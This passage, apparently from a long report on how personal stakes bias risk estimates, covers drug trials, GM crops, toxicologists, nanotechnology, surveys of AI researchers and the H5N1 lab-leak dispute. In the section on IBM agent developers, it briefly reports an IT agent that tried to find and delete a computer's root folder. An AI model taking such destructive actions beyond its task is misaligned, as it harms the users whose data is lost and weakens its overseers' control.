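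The overall figure combined two kinds of study. In studies of who paid for the trial, commercially funded trials gave slightly smaller effects, though again this could have been chance. In studies of whether the funder could influence the trial, a high risk of influence was associated with effects exaggerated by 12% on average. The difference between the two kinds of study was statistically significant (p = 0.02). This suggests that a company's control over a trial matters more than its money, because funding alone should have made a difference if wanting to please a funder were enough to distort the results.

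That conclusion is tentative. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, a 2022 conference abstract by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, described a larger database of 4,936 trials. In a preliminary analysis of about a fifth of them, commercially funded trials exaggerated effects by about 10%, and this time the result was statistically significant. The evidence from surgery is also mixed. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counted 11 studies of sponsorship in various surgical specialties, of which five found a link with positive results and six did not. These studies also concern benefit, so they can't show whether sponsored surgeons report fewer complications.

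### Company employees and genetically modified crops

A scientist whose employer makes the product has a more direct stake than one who receives a grant. *Association of financial or professional conflict of interest to research outcomes* (Diels, Cunha and colleagues, 2011) compared these two kinds of tie in 94 papers on genetically modified food and animal feed. One researcher recorded the ties, seeing only the funding statements and authors' affiliations. Two others judged whether each paper's conclusions favoured the product, without knowing how the first had classified it.

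| Tie to a company with an interest in the product | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| An author worked for one | 41 | 0 |
| No author worked for one | 39 | 12 |
| One funded the study | 5 | 1 |
| None funded it | 29 | 8 |

The table leaves out two neutral papers, and its comparison by funding also leaves out papers whose funding was unclear. If company employees had reached unfavourable conclusions as often as other authors, about ten of their 41 papers would have been unfavourable. None were, and this is very unlikely to be due to chance. Funding seemed to make no difference to the conclusions.

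The comparison of funding is too weak to support the conclusion that employment biases scientists and money doesn't. Only six papers had a declared funding conflict, which is too few to reveal anything but an enormous effect. Most papers by company employees listed no source of funding, although the employer seems the most likely one, so the comparison left out many of the papers in which money was most likely to matter.

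Of the 94 papers, 43 dealt with health risks, 23 with nutritional value and 28 with both. A paper could count as favourable because a modified maize fed chickens as well as ordinary maize did, which is not evidence of whether the maize was dangerous. The classification took account of the authors' tone as well as their formal conclusions.

The comparison can't show which step produced the difference. Companies may drop products that do badly in early tests, leaving their scientists to publish mostly on products that are safe. They may also leave unfavourable studies unpublished. Diels and colleagues add that licence agreements let seed companies forbid outsiders to study a product without permission, even after it goes on sale. If companies use that power to block critics, the independent papers are a selected group as well, and the true gap could be wider than the table shows.

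### Stakes without a sponsor

The researcher with the writing-style method has her career and reputation at stake, rather than drug company money. Medical researchers call such stakes non-financial interests, and know much less about them than about financial ones. In *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine*, Krejčíková, Korfitsen and colleagues (2026) found only a few studies of their effects. Most were observational, their quality varied, and few had been replicated.

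The leading example given by Krejčíková and colleagues is EXCEL, a trial that compared two treatments for a narrowed main artery of the heart. Cardiologists treat the condition by inserting a stent, a small tube that holds the artery open, while surgeons bypass the blockage. After five years, the two groups of patients did not differ on the trial's main measure, which combined deaths, strokes and heart attacks, but more of the patients with stents had died. According to Krejčíková and colleagues, the manuscript played down these deaths, and the chair of the trial's surgical committee resigned while the paper was on its way to publication. The European association of heart surgeons later withdrew from a guideline it had written with the cardiologists.

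The two professions had the same data, so they disagreed about interpretation. The authors had some grounds for caution, because deaths alone were a secondary measure, and researchers choose a trial's main measure in advance to stop people picking whichever result they like. The surgeons had their own professional stake in the success of bypass operations. A stent manufacturer also sponsored the trial, so we can't use this case to separate the effect of loyalty to a specialty from the effect of money.

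A non-financial stake can also make someone exaggerate a harm. The Australian obstetrician William McBride became famous for discovering that the drug thalidomide caused birth defects. He later became convinced that another drug, Debendox, did the same, and he falsified data to support this belief. Krejčíková and colleagues treat this as an extreme case of attachment to one's own theory.

There is better evidence that publicly funded researchers report their results selectively, though it concerns benefits rather than harms. May cites a 2015 study by Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin of large trials of treatments for heart disease, most of them funded by the US government. Among trials published before 2000, 57% reported that the treatment had an effect. After that, researchers had to register their plans before collecting data, and the figure fell to 8%. Earlier researchers had been freer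 to measure many things and report the ones that came out well. Treatments may also have become harder to improve on, so registration might not explain the whole fall. May also cites a survey in which 64% of more than 800 ecologists and evolutionary biologists admitted to having left out results that weren't statistically significant.

People who invent a treatment or a school programme often test it themselves, and their results may understate the harm it does when others use it. Suppose a surgeon devises an operation and reports complications in 2% of her patients, while other hospitals later report 6%. She may have been lenient about what counted as a complication, or she may be better at the operation after performing it hundreds of times. Independent doctors could check for leniency by reviewing her patients' records. If they also find 2%, her report was accurate, but it understates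 the risk for patients of less practised surgeons. A researcher who tests her method only with careful users could similarly underestimate its risk for others.

### Is the cause psychological?

May argues that conflicts of interest bias science through motivated reasoning. Scientists who want a drug to work may unknowingly choose a study design that favours it, then find reasons why the design was fair. The medical evidence fits this account, but it also fits several explanations in which conflicts of interest don't change anyone's judgement.

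Companies can choose people who already agree with them. If 50 authors think a drug is safe and 50 think it is dangerous, and the manufacturer pays 45 of the first group and 15 of the second to give talks, then 90% of the drug's supporters will have ties to the manufacturer, compared with 30% of its critics. That is close to the gap that Stelfox and colleagues found, even though no author in the example changed their mind. To rule this out, researchers would need to know what authors thought before they had any ties, which neither the calcium-channel blocker study nor the varenicline study measured.

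The published view may not be the named author's own. Fabbri and colleagues note that drug companies often hire communications firms to write favourable articles that appear under academics' names. If a firm drafted a paper's conclusion, a mismatch with the results is better evidence of the firm's instructions than of the named author's reasoning.

Adverse events missing from a paper are even weaker evidence of psychological bias. If a company's own files list a death and the paper doesn't, someone in the company knew about it. Bias may have led the authors to sincerely judge the death irrelevant, or they may have hidden it, and the paper would omit it in either case.

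The mismatches between results and conclusions fit motivated reasoning better than deliberate deception, because the authors published the numbers that undermine their conclusions. Someone trying to deceive readers would have had reason to hide those numbers. But authors may also expect busy readers to skip the results, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Researchers who study conflicts of interest may also have an intellectual stake. Andreas Lundh, for example, co-wrote the Cochrane review, the 2026 review of non-financial interests and both analyses of commercial funding. By their own reasoning, people who have spent years on the subject might be too ready to find such conflicts harmful. In their favour, the 2023 analysis reported no significant overall effect of commercial funding, and its authors called for others to confirm the 12% figure.

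Golder and colleagues could count the missing harms in medicine because a fuller record of the same trial existed elsewhere. In the researcher's field, if she leaves a possible fraud out of her paragraph, there is usually no second document to compare it with. If the idea never occurred to her, there will be no record of it in her files either.

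## Whether people who build a technology see less risk than other experts

Experts may hold views about a danger that they never publish, so several researchers have put the same questions to people in one field who have different employers or jobs. If having a stake in a product lowers estimates of its risk, people who make it should on average see less danger in it than people who study its hazards or regulate it. In most of these surveys, they do, but the gaps vary a lot in size, and a stake is only one possible reason for them.

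### Chemicals and nuclear waste

In a 1992 study, Nancy Kraus (later Nancy Neil), Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic surveyed 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology. *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shorter version of the study, reported an "affiliation bias", meaning that toxicologists who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated part of the survey with 150 toxicologists in Canada (*Intuitive Toxicology II*) and 312 in Britain (*Evaluating Chemical Risks*, 1996).

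The table shows how many agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, and how many agreed that if a study shows a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans.

| Country and statement | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada: cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 42% | 58% | 56% |
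| Canada: animals' reactions predict humans' | 68% | 72% | 68% |
| Britain: cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 30% | 39% | 35% |
| Britain: animals' reactions predict humans' | 52% | 37% | 50% |

Industry toxicologists in Canada trusted animal tests in general about as much as anyone, and those in Britain trusted them more than academics did. But their confidence dropped by 26 points in Canada and 22 in Britain once the test had found cancer. Among academics, it fell by 13 points in Canada and rose slightly in Britain. A low opinion of animal tests doesn't explain this difference. Industry toxicologists seem to have held the test to a stricter standard when the result was unwelcome.

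Bias is not the only possible explanation. The statement about cancer makes a stronger claim, and toxicologists have scientific reasons to doubt it. In Britain, 86% of all respondents agreed that animal studies overestimate cancer risks because some effects occur only at high doses. People who test products for a living may have seen more of these effects. To show a double standard, the researchers would also have had to ask about reassuring results, for example whether a chemical that causes no cancer in animals is probably safe for humans. Neither the Canadian nor the British survey included such a question.

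The gap also shrank each time. American academics were 27 percentage points more likely than industry toxicologists to accept the cancer statement, but British academics were only about 10 points more likely. The British survey included roughly 116 industry toxicologists and 82 academics, so a 10-point gap could be due to chance.

Another British result suggests that the industry toxicologists' judgements reflected more than their employers' interest in their products. The academics were over 15 percentage points more likely than the industry toxicologists to rate workplace chemicals, suntanning and alcoholic drinks as moderate or high risks. A chemical company has little reason to care what its staff think of suntanning, so perhaps industry attracts people who worry less about risks in general.

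Women rated most hazards higher than men did, and they made up a larger share of the academics (38%) than of those in industry (23%). But even if women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to call a hazard moderate or high, this would explain only about three points of the gap between the two groups.

*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) reports a similar result from a larger sample, using surveys of 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear waste. Those who worked for universities or for state and local governments tended to see greater risks from nuclear energy and waste than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private research laboratories. Life scientists saw more risk than physicists, chemists and engineers, but the differences between employers remained after Barke and Jenkins-Smith accounted for field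 of research.

The respondents appear to be the 570 scientists from Colorado and 441 from New Mexico surveyed in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, a study by Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues for the US government's Sandia National Laboratories. Both states have large federal sites that produce or use nuclear materials. That may be why federal scientists leaned towards the low estimates here, while government toxicologists in North America answered much like academics. Government employees' stakes in a technology depend on whether the government owns it or regulates it.

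### Nanotechnology

Most people who develop nanotechnology, which uses materials built at a scale of billionths of a metre, work in universities. A survey of them can therefore show whether developers see less risk even when few work for a company.

In 2007 Powell interviewed 20 scientists at an American university. Most of those developing nanotechnologies saw no new or substantial risks, while most of those who might later study the health effects worried that there could be some. In *Scientists versus Regulators* (2014), Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues tested for this kind of difference using a 2010 survey of 404 experts in the US and Canada.

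| Group | Number | "Benefits greatly outweigh risks" | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists and engineers who develop nanomaterials | 180 | 61% | 11% |
| Scientists who study health and environmental hazards | 121 | 44% | 16% |
| Regulators and government scientists | 103 | 28% | 23% |

Respondents also rated the risk of 14 situations, such as workers handling nanomaterials or companies adding them to cosmetics. The developers gave the lowest average ratings and the regulators the highest, though the differences were small. All three groups ranked the situations in much the same order, so they seem to have disagreed mainly about the overall level of risk.

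Beaudrie and colleagues then checked whether a person's role still predicted the ratings among otherwise similar people. Once they allowed for gender, education and year of graduation, the difference between developers and hazard scientists was no longer statistically significant. The difference between developers and regulators was also no longer significant after allowing for academic discipline and employer.

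Role may still affect how experts judge risk, but it overlapped heavily with discipline in this survey. Among the developers, 85% came purely from the physical sciences, compared with 14% of the hazard scientists and 6% of the regulators, so there were very few physicists among the regulators to compare with those who made the materials. If training in physics leads people both to build things and to think them safe, this survey can't separate the effect of building from the effect of the training.

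The best predictor of how risky someone found nanotechnology was how risky they found ten other things, including vaccines, pesticides and lead paint. As with the British toxicologists and suntanning, this suggests that people's general outlook affects how they judge a particular risk. People who worry less about risk may be more likely to become developers, and this self-selection would produce the gap. But having a stake in one technology might also make people less worried about technology in general, and a single survey can't show which came first.

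Developers can worry more than outsiders about some risks. For *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (2007), Scheufele, Corley and colleagues asked 363 leading American nanotechnology researchers and 1,015 members of the public the same questions. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists*, 20% of the scientists and 15% of the public were concerned about new forms of pollution. More than 30% of the scientists feared new health problems, compared with 20% of the public. The public worried more about the other five dangers, including loss of privacy, loss of jobs and self-replicating robots.

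Scheufele and colleagues thought the scientists were more worried than the public about health and pollution because scientists and officials had been debating the lack of research on those risks, a debate most of the public had heard little about. If so, the scientists' knowledge raised their concern more than any wish to see less risk lowered it, at least when they are compared with people who knew almost nothing about the subject.

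The result is compatible with the survey of the 404 experts, because a developer can worry more than the public about pollution and still worry less than a toxicologist. The public is a poor baseline for judging bias. In Canada, 82% of the public thought that a chemical that causes cancer in animals will cause it in humans, while only 51% of toxicologists did. Much of that difference probably reflects what toxicologists know about doses.

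### AI researchers

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, most of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average rating for five of them.

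| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

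Field describes the sample as 66% academics, 16% industry staff and 9% safety researchers, but many people did not finish the survey. The averages fit groups of about 55 academics, 14 people in industry and just seven safety researchers. (Every figure in the safety column is a multiple of one-seventh, for instance.)

People in industry and academics differed by 0.3 points on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. We can learn almost nothing from that difference, because with groups this small, chance alone would often produce a gap of that size. People in industry were also the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time, which we wouldn't expect if their employers' interests shaped their answers.

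Although there were only seven safety researchers, the gap between them and everyone else is much too large to be due to chance. But most of them came from one fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey, so they may not be typical of safety researchers elsewhere. They had also chosen to work on AI safety, presumably because they already thought the risk was serious.

Field suggests that sceptics may not know the arguments. For example, 70% of the academics had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, or about 5% of the variation). The worry may also have come first, because people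 who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it.

The survey included a small test of whether ignorance explains the scepticism. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four passages. Three warned about technological risks, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, and the data weren't strong enough to show that any passage had an effect. But reading one short passage is a weak substitute for knowing a literature, so ignorance may still explain part of the gap.

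The safety researchers, for their part, knew somewhat less than the others about ordinary machine learning, so someone who builds AI systems could fairly reply that the people warning about those systems don't know how they work.

### Which risks get attention

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM. All of them built AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks by themselves, for example by searching a database or running commands. Each developer ranked five risks to their own product and explained the order. They also described how their team had tried to deal with one risk, which surveys of opinion can't show.

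The developers readily named risks that would stop the product working well. Nineteen brought up inaccuracy, and 16 mentioned actions that nobody could explain or trace. When they ranked risks, they prioritised those that threatened the agent's performance, popularity with users or legal compliance. Lee and colleagues point out that job losses and privacy are among the public's main worries about AI, but few developers treated them as central. Many did worry about agents leaking confidential data, which overlaps with privacy but is also something clients complain about.

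They were more reluctant to act when a safeguard conflicted with the product's goals. Twenty-two said that safeguards added to engineering costs, and 12 said that they made the agent perform worse. One developer said that "the more you limit these tools", the less valuable the product becomes. Fifteen described risks that they couldn't control or saw as another team's responsibility.

These answers are better explained by developers admitting a harm and then ignoring it than by developers making a distorted estimate of the risk. A developer who puts off a safeguard because of a deadline may know exactly how dangerous the agent is. Some developers gave a risk higher priority because nobody yet understood how to prevent it, so they did not simply neglect whatever was hard to fix.

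Lee and colleagues interviewed no outsiders, so we can't tell whether hazard specialists would have ranked the same risks differently. All 35 developers had experience dealing with risks, which probably made them more alert to risks than the average developer. The interviewer also worked at IBM at the time, so some developers may have been guarded.

One story from the interviews suggests that outsiders can help spot risks. A cybersecurity team flagged an IT agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains every file on a computer. The team worked for the same company, so it wasn't entirely disinterested, but its job was to look for danger rather than finish the agent.

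The researcher with the writing-style method might sort her risks the same way. Reviewers will complain if the method sometimes produces clumsy emails, and she will fix it. But if it produces perfect emails that criminals could use, it is working as she intended, and adding a safeguard might make her results look worse.

### Stakes in finding a danger

High estimates of risk may be biased too, though this section has so far questioned only low ones. The surveys show that groups of experts disagree, but not which group is closer to the truth. The developers of nanomaterials may have been complacent, or the regulators may have been too cautious. Regulators have reason to fear blame if they approve something harmful, and scientists who study hazards will find it easier to get grants if the hazards seem real.

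AI safety researchers have the same kind of stake. If everyone became convinced that advanced AI was harmless, they would lose their funding and much of their standing, and years of their work would look pointless. This stake doesn't make them wrong, just as a developer's salary doesn't make her wrong, but stakes like these are why someone who sells fraud protection should not be the outside assessor of the writing-style method.

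Critics can also have political reasons for their views. Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, proposed that some influential groups' worries about new technologies partly stood in for their criticisms of American society. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues, more even-handedly, that values and ideologies affect scientists' views of risk as well as the public's, particularly at the limits of the scientists' expertise.

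The evidence that scientists' social and political attitudes predict how they see risks is mixed. The toxicologists' general attitudes were correlated with their risk ratings. In Canada, for example, those who thought society should treat people more equally saw somewhat more danger in a long list of hazards. But in the surveys from Colorado and New Mexico, political ideology was an important predictor of how state legislators, though not scientists, saw the risks of nuclear waste.

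### When both sides have a motive

If both sides have a stake, each can point to the other's as a reason to dismiss what they say. A developer can say that the safety researcher needs AI to be dangerous, and the researcher can reply that the developer needs it to be safe. Neither remark gives any information about AI, so some people conclude that accusing someone of a motive doesn't help resolve the disagreement.

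Bayes' rule shows how far this objection goes. Suppose a company would call its new tool safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 80% of the time if it were dangerous. Its reassurance is then weak evidence, and someone who thought there was a 10% chance of danger should lower that only to about 9%. Now suppose a campaign group would call the tool dangerous 95% of the time if it were dangerous and 80% of the time if it were safe. After hearing only the group, the same person should go from 10% to about 12%. After hearing both, she should be back at exactly 10%.

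Motives can't show whether a tool is dangerous. A company's unreliable reassurance gives us no reason to change our estimate of the risk, though people often mistake it for evidence of danger. Knowing about the motives is still useful because it gives us reason not to rely on either side's word. If the company publishes test results that anyone can check, those results keep their value whoever paid for them.

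Even if we set motives aside, a disagreement often remains to be examined. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to break down arguments about AI risk made by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, the two sides differed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about present facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree that human extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

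Koçak and colleagues make no claims about why the guests argue as they do. Their method can't rule out motivated reasoning, since forecasts are the judgements most open to wishful thinking. But it identifies questions that people could investigate without first deciding who is biased.

A critic who accuses an expert of motivated reasoning needs evidence that we wouldn't expect from honest disagreement. One example would be a developer who found faults in a safety test of her own tool but accepted an identical test of a rival's. A safety researcher might show the opposite bias by scrutinizing reassuring results more harshly than alarming ones.

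If developers' risk estimates tended to rise soon after they left a company, and those of similar colleagues who stayed did not, their stake in the company would be a plausible cause of the earlier, lower estimates. It wouldn't be certain, because people who are becoming worried may be more likely to leave.

Comparing risk estimates with outcomes would show who errs and in which direction. Suppose developers and critics each estimate the chance of serious misuse for the same 100 tools. The developers' estimates average 4%, the critics' 30%, and criminals seriously misuse 12 of the tools. The developers were then too optimistic and the critics too pessimistic, though the comparison wouldn't show why. Nobody can make this comparison for human extinction, which is one reason people arguing about it turn to motives so quickly.

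### Developers who warn

People seem more believable when they speak against their own interests. If the company in the example would admit to danger 20% of the time when its tool was dangerous and 5% of the time when it was safe, an admission would have a likelihood ratio of 4. That should raise an estimated 10% chance of danger to about 31%, far more than the campaign group's warning does.

Field cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped create modern AI and argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. Leading AI companies have also called for more attention to safety and compared the danger to nuclear war. But LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe below 1%.

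Warnings from people who built a technology show that developers can see great danger in their own work. They can't show that developers as a group are unbiased, because a few prominent developers could give such warnings even if developers' average estimate of the risk were low. Three people who won a prize for the same work can disagree completely, so we can't decide which of them to believe from past achievement alone.

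A warning isn't always clearly against the speaker's interests. Saying that AI could end civilisation also implies that it is extremely powerful, which may appeal to investors. If a company would issue such a warning 50% of the time when the danger was real and 40% of the time when it wasn't, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.25, so the warning would be weak evidence of danger. Someone who becomes famous for a warning also gains an interest in having been right.

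A developer can also fear AI in general but underestimate the risks of her own system. She may think that other companies are reckless and hers is careful, much as the Swedish researchers rated their own conduct above their colleagues'. She can warn about the distant future without delaying her next product, but admitting a specific harm from that product could set her back now. Some companies list such harms in the documents they publish with their models, and those lists are better evidence of how they judge their own work than a statement about extinction.

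## Where bias can enter a risk estimate: the H5N1 laboratory dispute

Anyone who estimates the harm their own work could do has to make several choices, and a wish or an existing opinion could influence each of them. The table lists seven choices that come up in almost any such estimate, using the researcher and her writing-style method as the example.

| Choice | What a favourable slant would look like | An innocent reason for the same choice |
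|---|---|---|
| Which harms count | She covers fraud but not harassment | She knows of no harassment with similar tools |
| Who could cause them | She considers only people who download her code | She has no data on anyone who might copy the idea |
| How likely each step is | She relies on the survey that found the fewest frauds | That survey covers the tools most like hers |
| How bad the outcome is | She uses a typical loss and ignores the worst ones | News reports make the worst losses look more common than they are |
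| How well safeguards work | She assumes spam filters will do as well against criminals as in her tests | She has tested the filters and her critics haven't |
| What would happen without the work | She says a rival would publish the method anyway | A rival really is about to |
| How to word the uncertainty | She writes "no evidence of misuse" when nobody has looked for any | The sentence is true, and she has no space for more |

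Several choices that all lower a risk estimate are more suspicious than one, but they don't prove bias, because an excellent safeguard could justify more than one low figure.

### How small slants multiply

People often estimate a risk by multiplying several numbers, so a small bias in each can have a large effect on the result. Suppose the researcher wants to estimate yearly losses from fraud. She thinks 200 criminals will find her code, 40% of them will get it working, each of those will send 1,000 emails, 1% of the emails will succeed, and each success will cost the victim $500. That comes to $400,000 a year.

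If she halves all five figures, the total falls to $12,500, or 1/32 of the original, because the halvings multiply. None of the lower figures (100 criminals, 20%, 500 emails, 0.5% and $250) would look absurd by itself. Even taking only 20% off each figure would cut the total by two-thirds.

Honest mistakes usually do less damage because, unlike slanted ones, they partly cancel out, with some too high and others too low. A critic who doubled all five figures would get $12.8 million, 1,024 times the author's lower total.

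### The H5N1 estimates

In 2014 and 2015, virologists and their critics produced a far larger gap between risk estimates when they argued about H5N1, a bird flu virus that has killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it but doesn't spread easily between people. According to Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*, the virologist Ron Fouchier announced in 2011 that his laboratory at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had altered the virus so that it could spread between mammals. A laboratory in Wisconsin did similar research. Supporters said the work could help people prepare for pandemics, while critics feared that a laboratory worker would catch an altered virus and start one.

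The lead researchers on the two studies and 37 colleagues paused this research in January 2012, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes. They planned to stop for 60 days but waited about a year. In 2014, after safety lapses at its own laboratories, the US government stopped funding new studies of this kind, and both sides tried to quantify the risk.

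*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the government's decision. US records of accidents with dangerous microbes and toxins between 2004 and 2010 showed that workers caught four infections in laboratories at the second-highest level of containment. This happened over 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory working for one year), a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this rate by the chance that one infection would spread around the world, which they put at between 5% and 60%, and got a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

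In January 2015, Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that this ignored the precautions in his own laboratory. He used the same records but counted people instead of laboratories. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he put the rate of viral infection at less than one per 70,000 person-years. He divided that rate by 10 for stronger containment and better training, by about 3 for vaccination and by 5 for antiviral drugs. The result was less than a 1 in 10 million chance of infection per person-year, or less than one infection in a million years for the ten people with access to the laboratory.

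Fouchier then reduced the critics' estimate of 5% to 60% too. He divided it by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers should give off less virus, by 100 again because the laboratory would quarantine them, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets rather than humans. He concluded that an infection would spread beyond the worker "far less frequently than once every 33 billion years". He called this probability negligible, given that the Earth is only 5 billion years old.

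The biochemist Lynn Klotz joined the argument in April with *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time* (Klotz, 2015), which used three infection rates, from the critics' figure down to Fouchier's. For all three, Klotz assumed that an infection had a 10% chance of causing a pandemic and that a pandemic would kill 140 million people.

Rozell (2015) complained in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* that inconsistent units made the estimates almost impossible to compare. The table below therefore gives every probability per laboratory per year, assuming a laboratory of ten people for Fouchier's estimate.

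| | Fouchier | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Klotz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection | Below 1 in 1 million | At least 1 in 500 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 500 |
| Chance that an infection spreads | Below 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 33,000 | 5% to 60% | 10% |
| Chance of both | Below 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 5,000 |
| Deaths in a pandemic | No figure | 17 million to 1.6 billion | 140 million |
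| Average deaths per laboratory-year | No figure | 1,700 to 1.6 million | 14 to 28,000 |

Fouchier's row for spread differs slightly from the others because it describes an infection that passes to someone else, which need not become a pandemic. The comparison is still reasonable because he started from his critics' figures for worldwide spread.

His multiplication is correct, and the figure of 33 billion years comes from the higher end of his range. Undark later quoted his probability per person as if it applied to the whole laboratory, so the figure it gave was ten times too small.

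Lipsitch and Inglesby understated both ends of their range of possible death tolls. Their lowest figure was 2 million, but if 24% of 7 billion people caught the virus and 1% of them died, there would be 17 million deaths. Their highest figure was 1.4 billion and should have been 1.6 billion. Both errors weakened the two critics' argument by making the research look less dangerous. The table uses the corrected numbers.

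### Where the gap comes from

Fouchier's estimate is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Eight differences account for all of it.

| What Fouchier changed | How many times lower it makes the estimate |
|---|---|
| Counted fewer than one infection instead of four | 4 |
| Counted ten workers instead of the average 34 | 3.4 |
| Allowed for containment and training | 10 |
| Allowed for vaccination | 2.9 |
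| Allowed for antiviral drugs | 5 |
| Assumed that infected workers give off less virus | 100 |
| Allowed for quarantine | 100 |
| Allowed for adaptation to ferrets | 2 |

The first five changes make an infection about 2,000 times less likely, and the last three make its spread 20,000 times less likely. The chance of spread therefore accounts for most of the gap, and nearly all of the reduction in spread comes from the two factors of 100. Without them, Fouchier's 33 billion years would be 3.3 million.

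Klotz's calculation shows how much the chance of spread matters. Even with Fouchier's infection rate, Klotz got an average of 14 deaths per laboratory-year. If Klotz had also used Fouchier's highest figure for spread, the average would have been 0.004.

Klotz argued that no ethics board would approve a study with 14 potential deaths a year. The comparison is open to question because 14 is an average, based on a 1 in 10 million chance each year of 140 million deaths. In almost all years, nobody would die. Rozell points out that a 0.1% chance of 999 deaths has the same average as a 99.9% chance of one death, though the two raise different ethical questions.

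### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying the effects of several safeguards is correct only if each works just as well when the others have failed. Some of Fouchier's safeguards probably don't, because antiviral treatment and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the accident. If nobody does, the worker gets neither.

Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, simulated what would happen if a new flu strain escaped through a laboratory's workers. The study put the chance that an escape would go undetected at 5% to 15%, according to Rozell. Suppose the true figure is 10%. If drugs and quarantine make spread 10,000 times less likely in the other 90% of cases but do nothing in this 10%, they reduce the overall chance of spread only about tenfold. Fouchier's 33 billion years then becomes 33 million,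 even if all his other figures are right. (Vaccination might still help a little when nobody notices the infection.)

Earlier safeguards can also remove the cases in which later ones would have worked. Of 100 accidents that would each cause an infection without treatment, staff might notice 90, and drugs might prevent 80% of those 90 infections. That would leave 18 infections that people are watching for and 10 that nobody knows about, raising the unnoticed share from 10% to 36%.

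In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that the accident records already include many workers who had vaccines and prompt treatment, so lowering the risk estimate again for those benefits counts them twice. They also thought that vaccination and treatment would make a worker about 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. Even this smaller reduction assumes the vaccine and drugs work against the altered virus, which nobody can be sure of before an experiment.

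Some accidents bypass all of a laboratory's safeguards at once, because dangerous material reaches people elsewhere who don't know what they are handling. In three incidents in 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent out material that they wrongly believed was harmless or free of a dangerous flu virus.

In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, Fouchier answered that the CDC incidents hadn't infected anyone, so it was unclear how they should change his figures. He was right that they don't supply an infection rate, but they do show how several safeguards can fail for the same reason, a possibility his multiplication left out.

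### Can general accident records describe one laboratory?

Fouchier had good reasons to think his laboratory was safer than average. Staff handled the virus only inside airtight boxes, whereas most laboratories at the same biosafety level used open-fronted cabinets. Staff worked in pairs when handling animals, and inspectors from two governments checked the facility. He could object to a risk estimate based on the average laboratory, just as a driver with good brakes and no convictions could object to one based on the national accident rate.

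Fouchier wrote that nobody knew exactly how much safer each measure made the laboratory, and that he assumed a factor of at least 10. His critics agreed that the estimate should make some allowance for the precautions, but called this number arbitrary.

Gryphon Scientific, a company that later assessed the risk for the US government, observed that people spill things or slip with scissors equally often whatever microbe they are working on. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Supplementary material for “Human error in high-biocontainment labs”* (2019) identifies human error as the main cause of incidents in high-containment laboratories. General records may therefore be a fair guide to how often Fouchier's staff would make mistakes but a poor guide to how often those mistakes would infect someone, because an airtight box might contain a spill that an open cabinet would not.

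The risk estimate also depends heavily on which infection record is used, even before any adjustments. The records that both sides used show four infections in 70,000 person-years. Lipsitch and Inglesby also cited laboratories run by a US research institute, where workers caught three infections in 634,500 hours. That is about a 1% risk of infection per full-time year, some 170 times the rate in the shared records. Part of the difference may be because the 70,000 person-years include everyone with permission to enter, however little time they spent inside.

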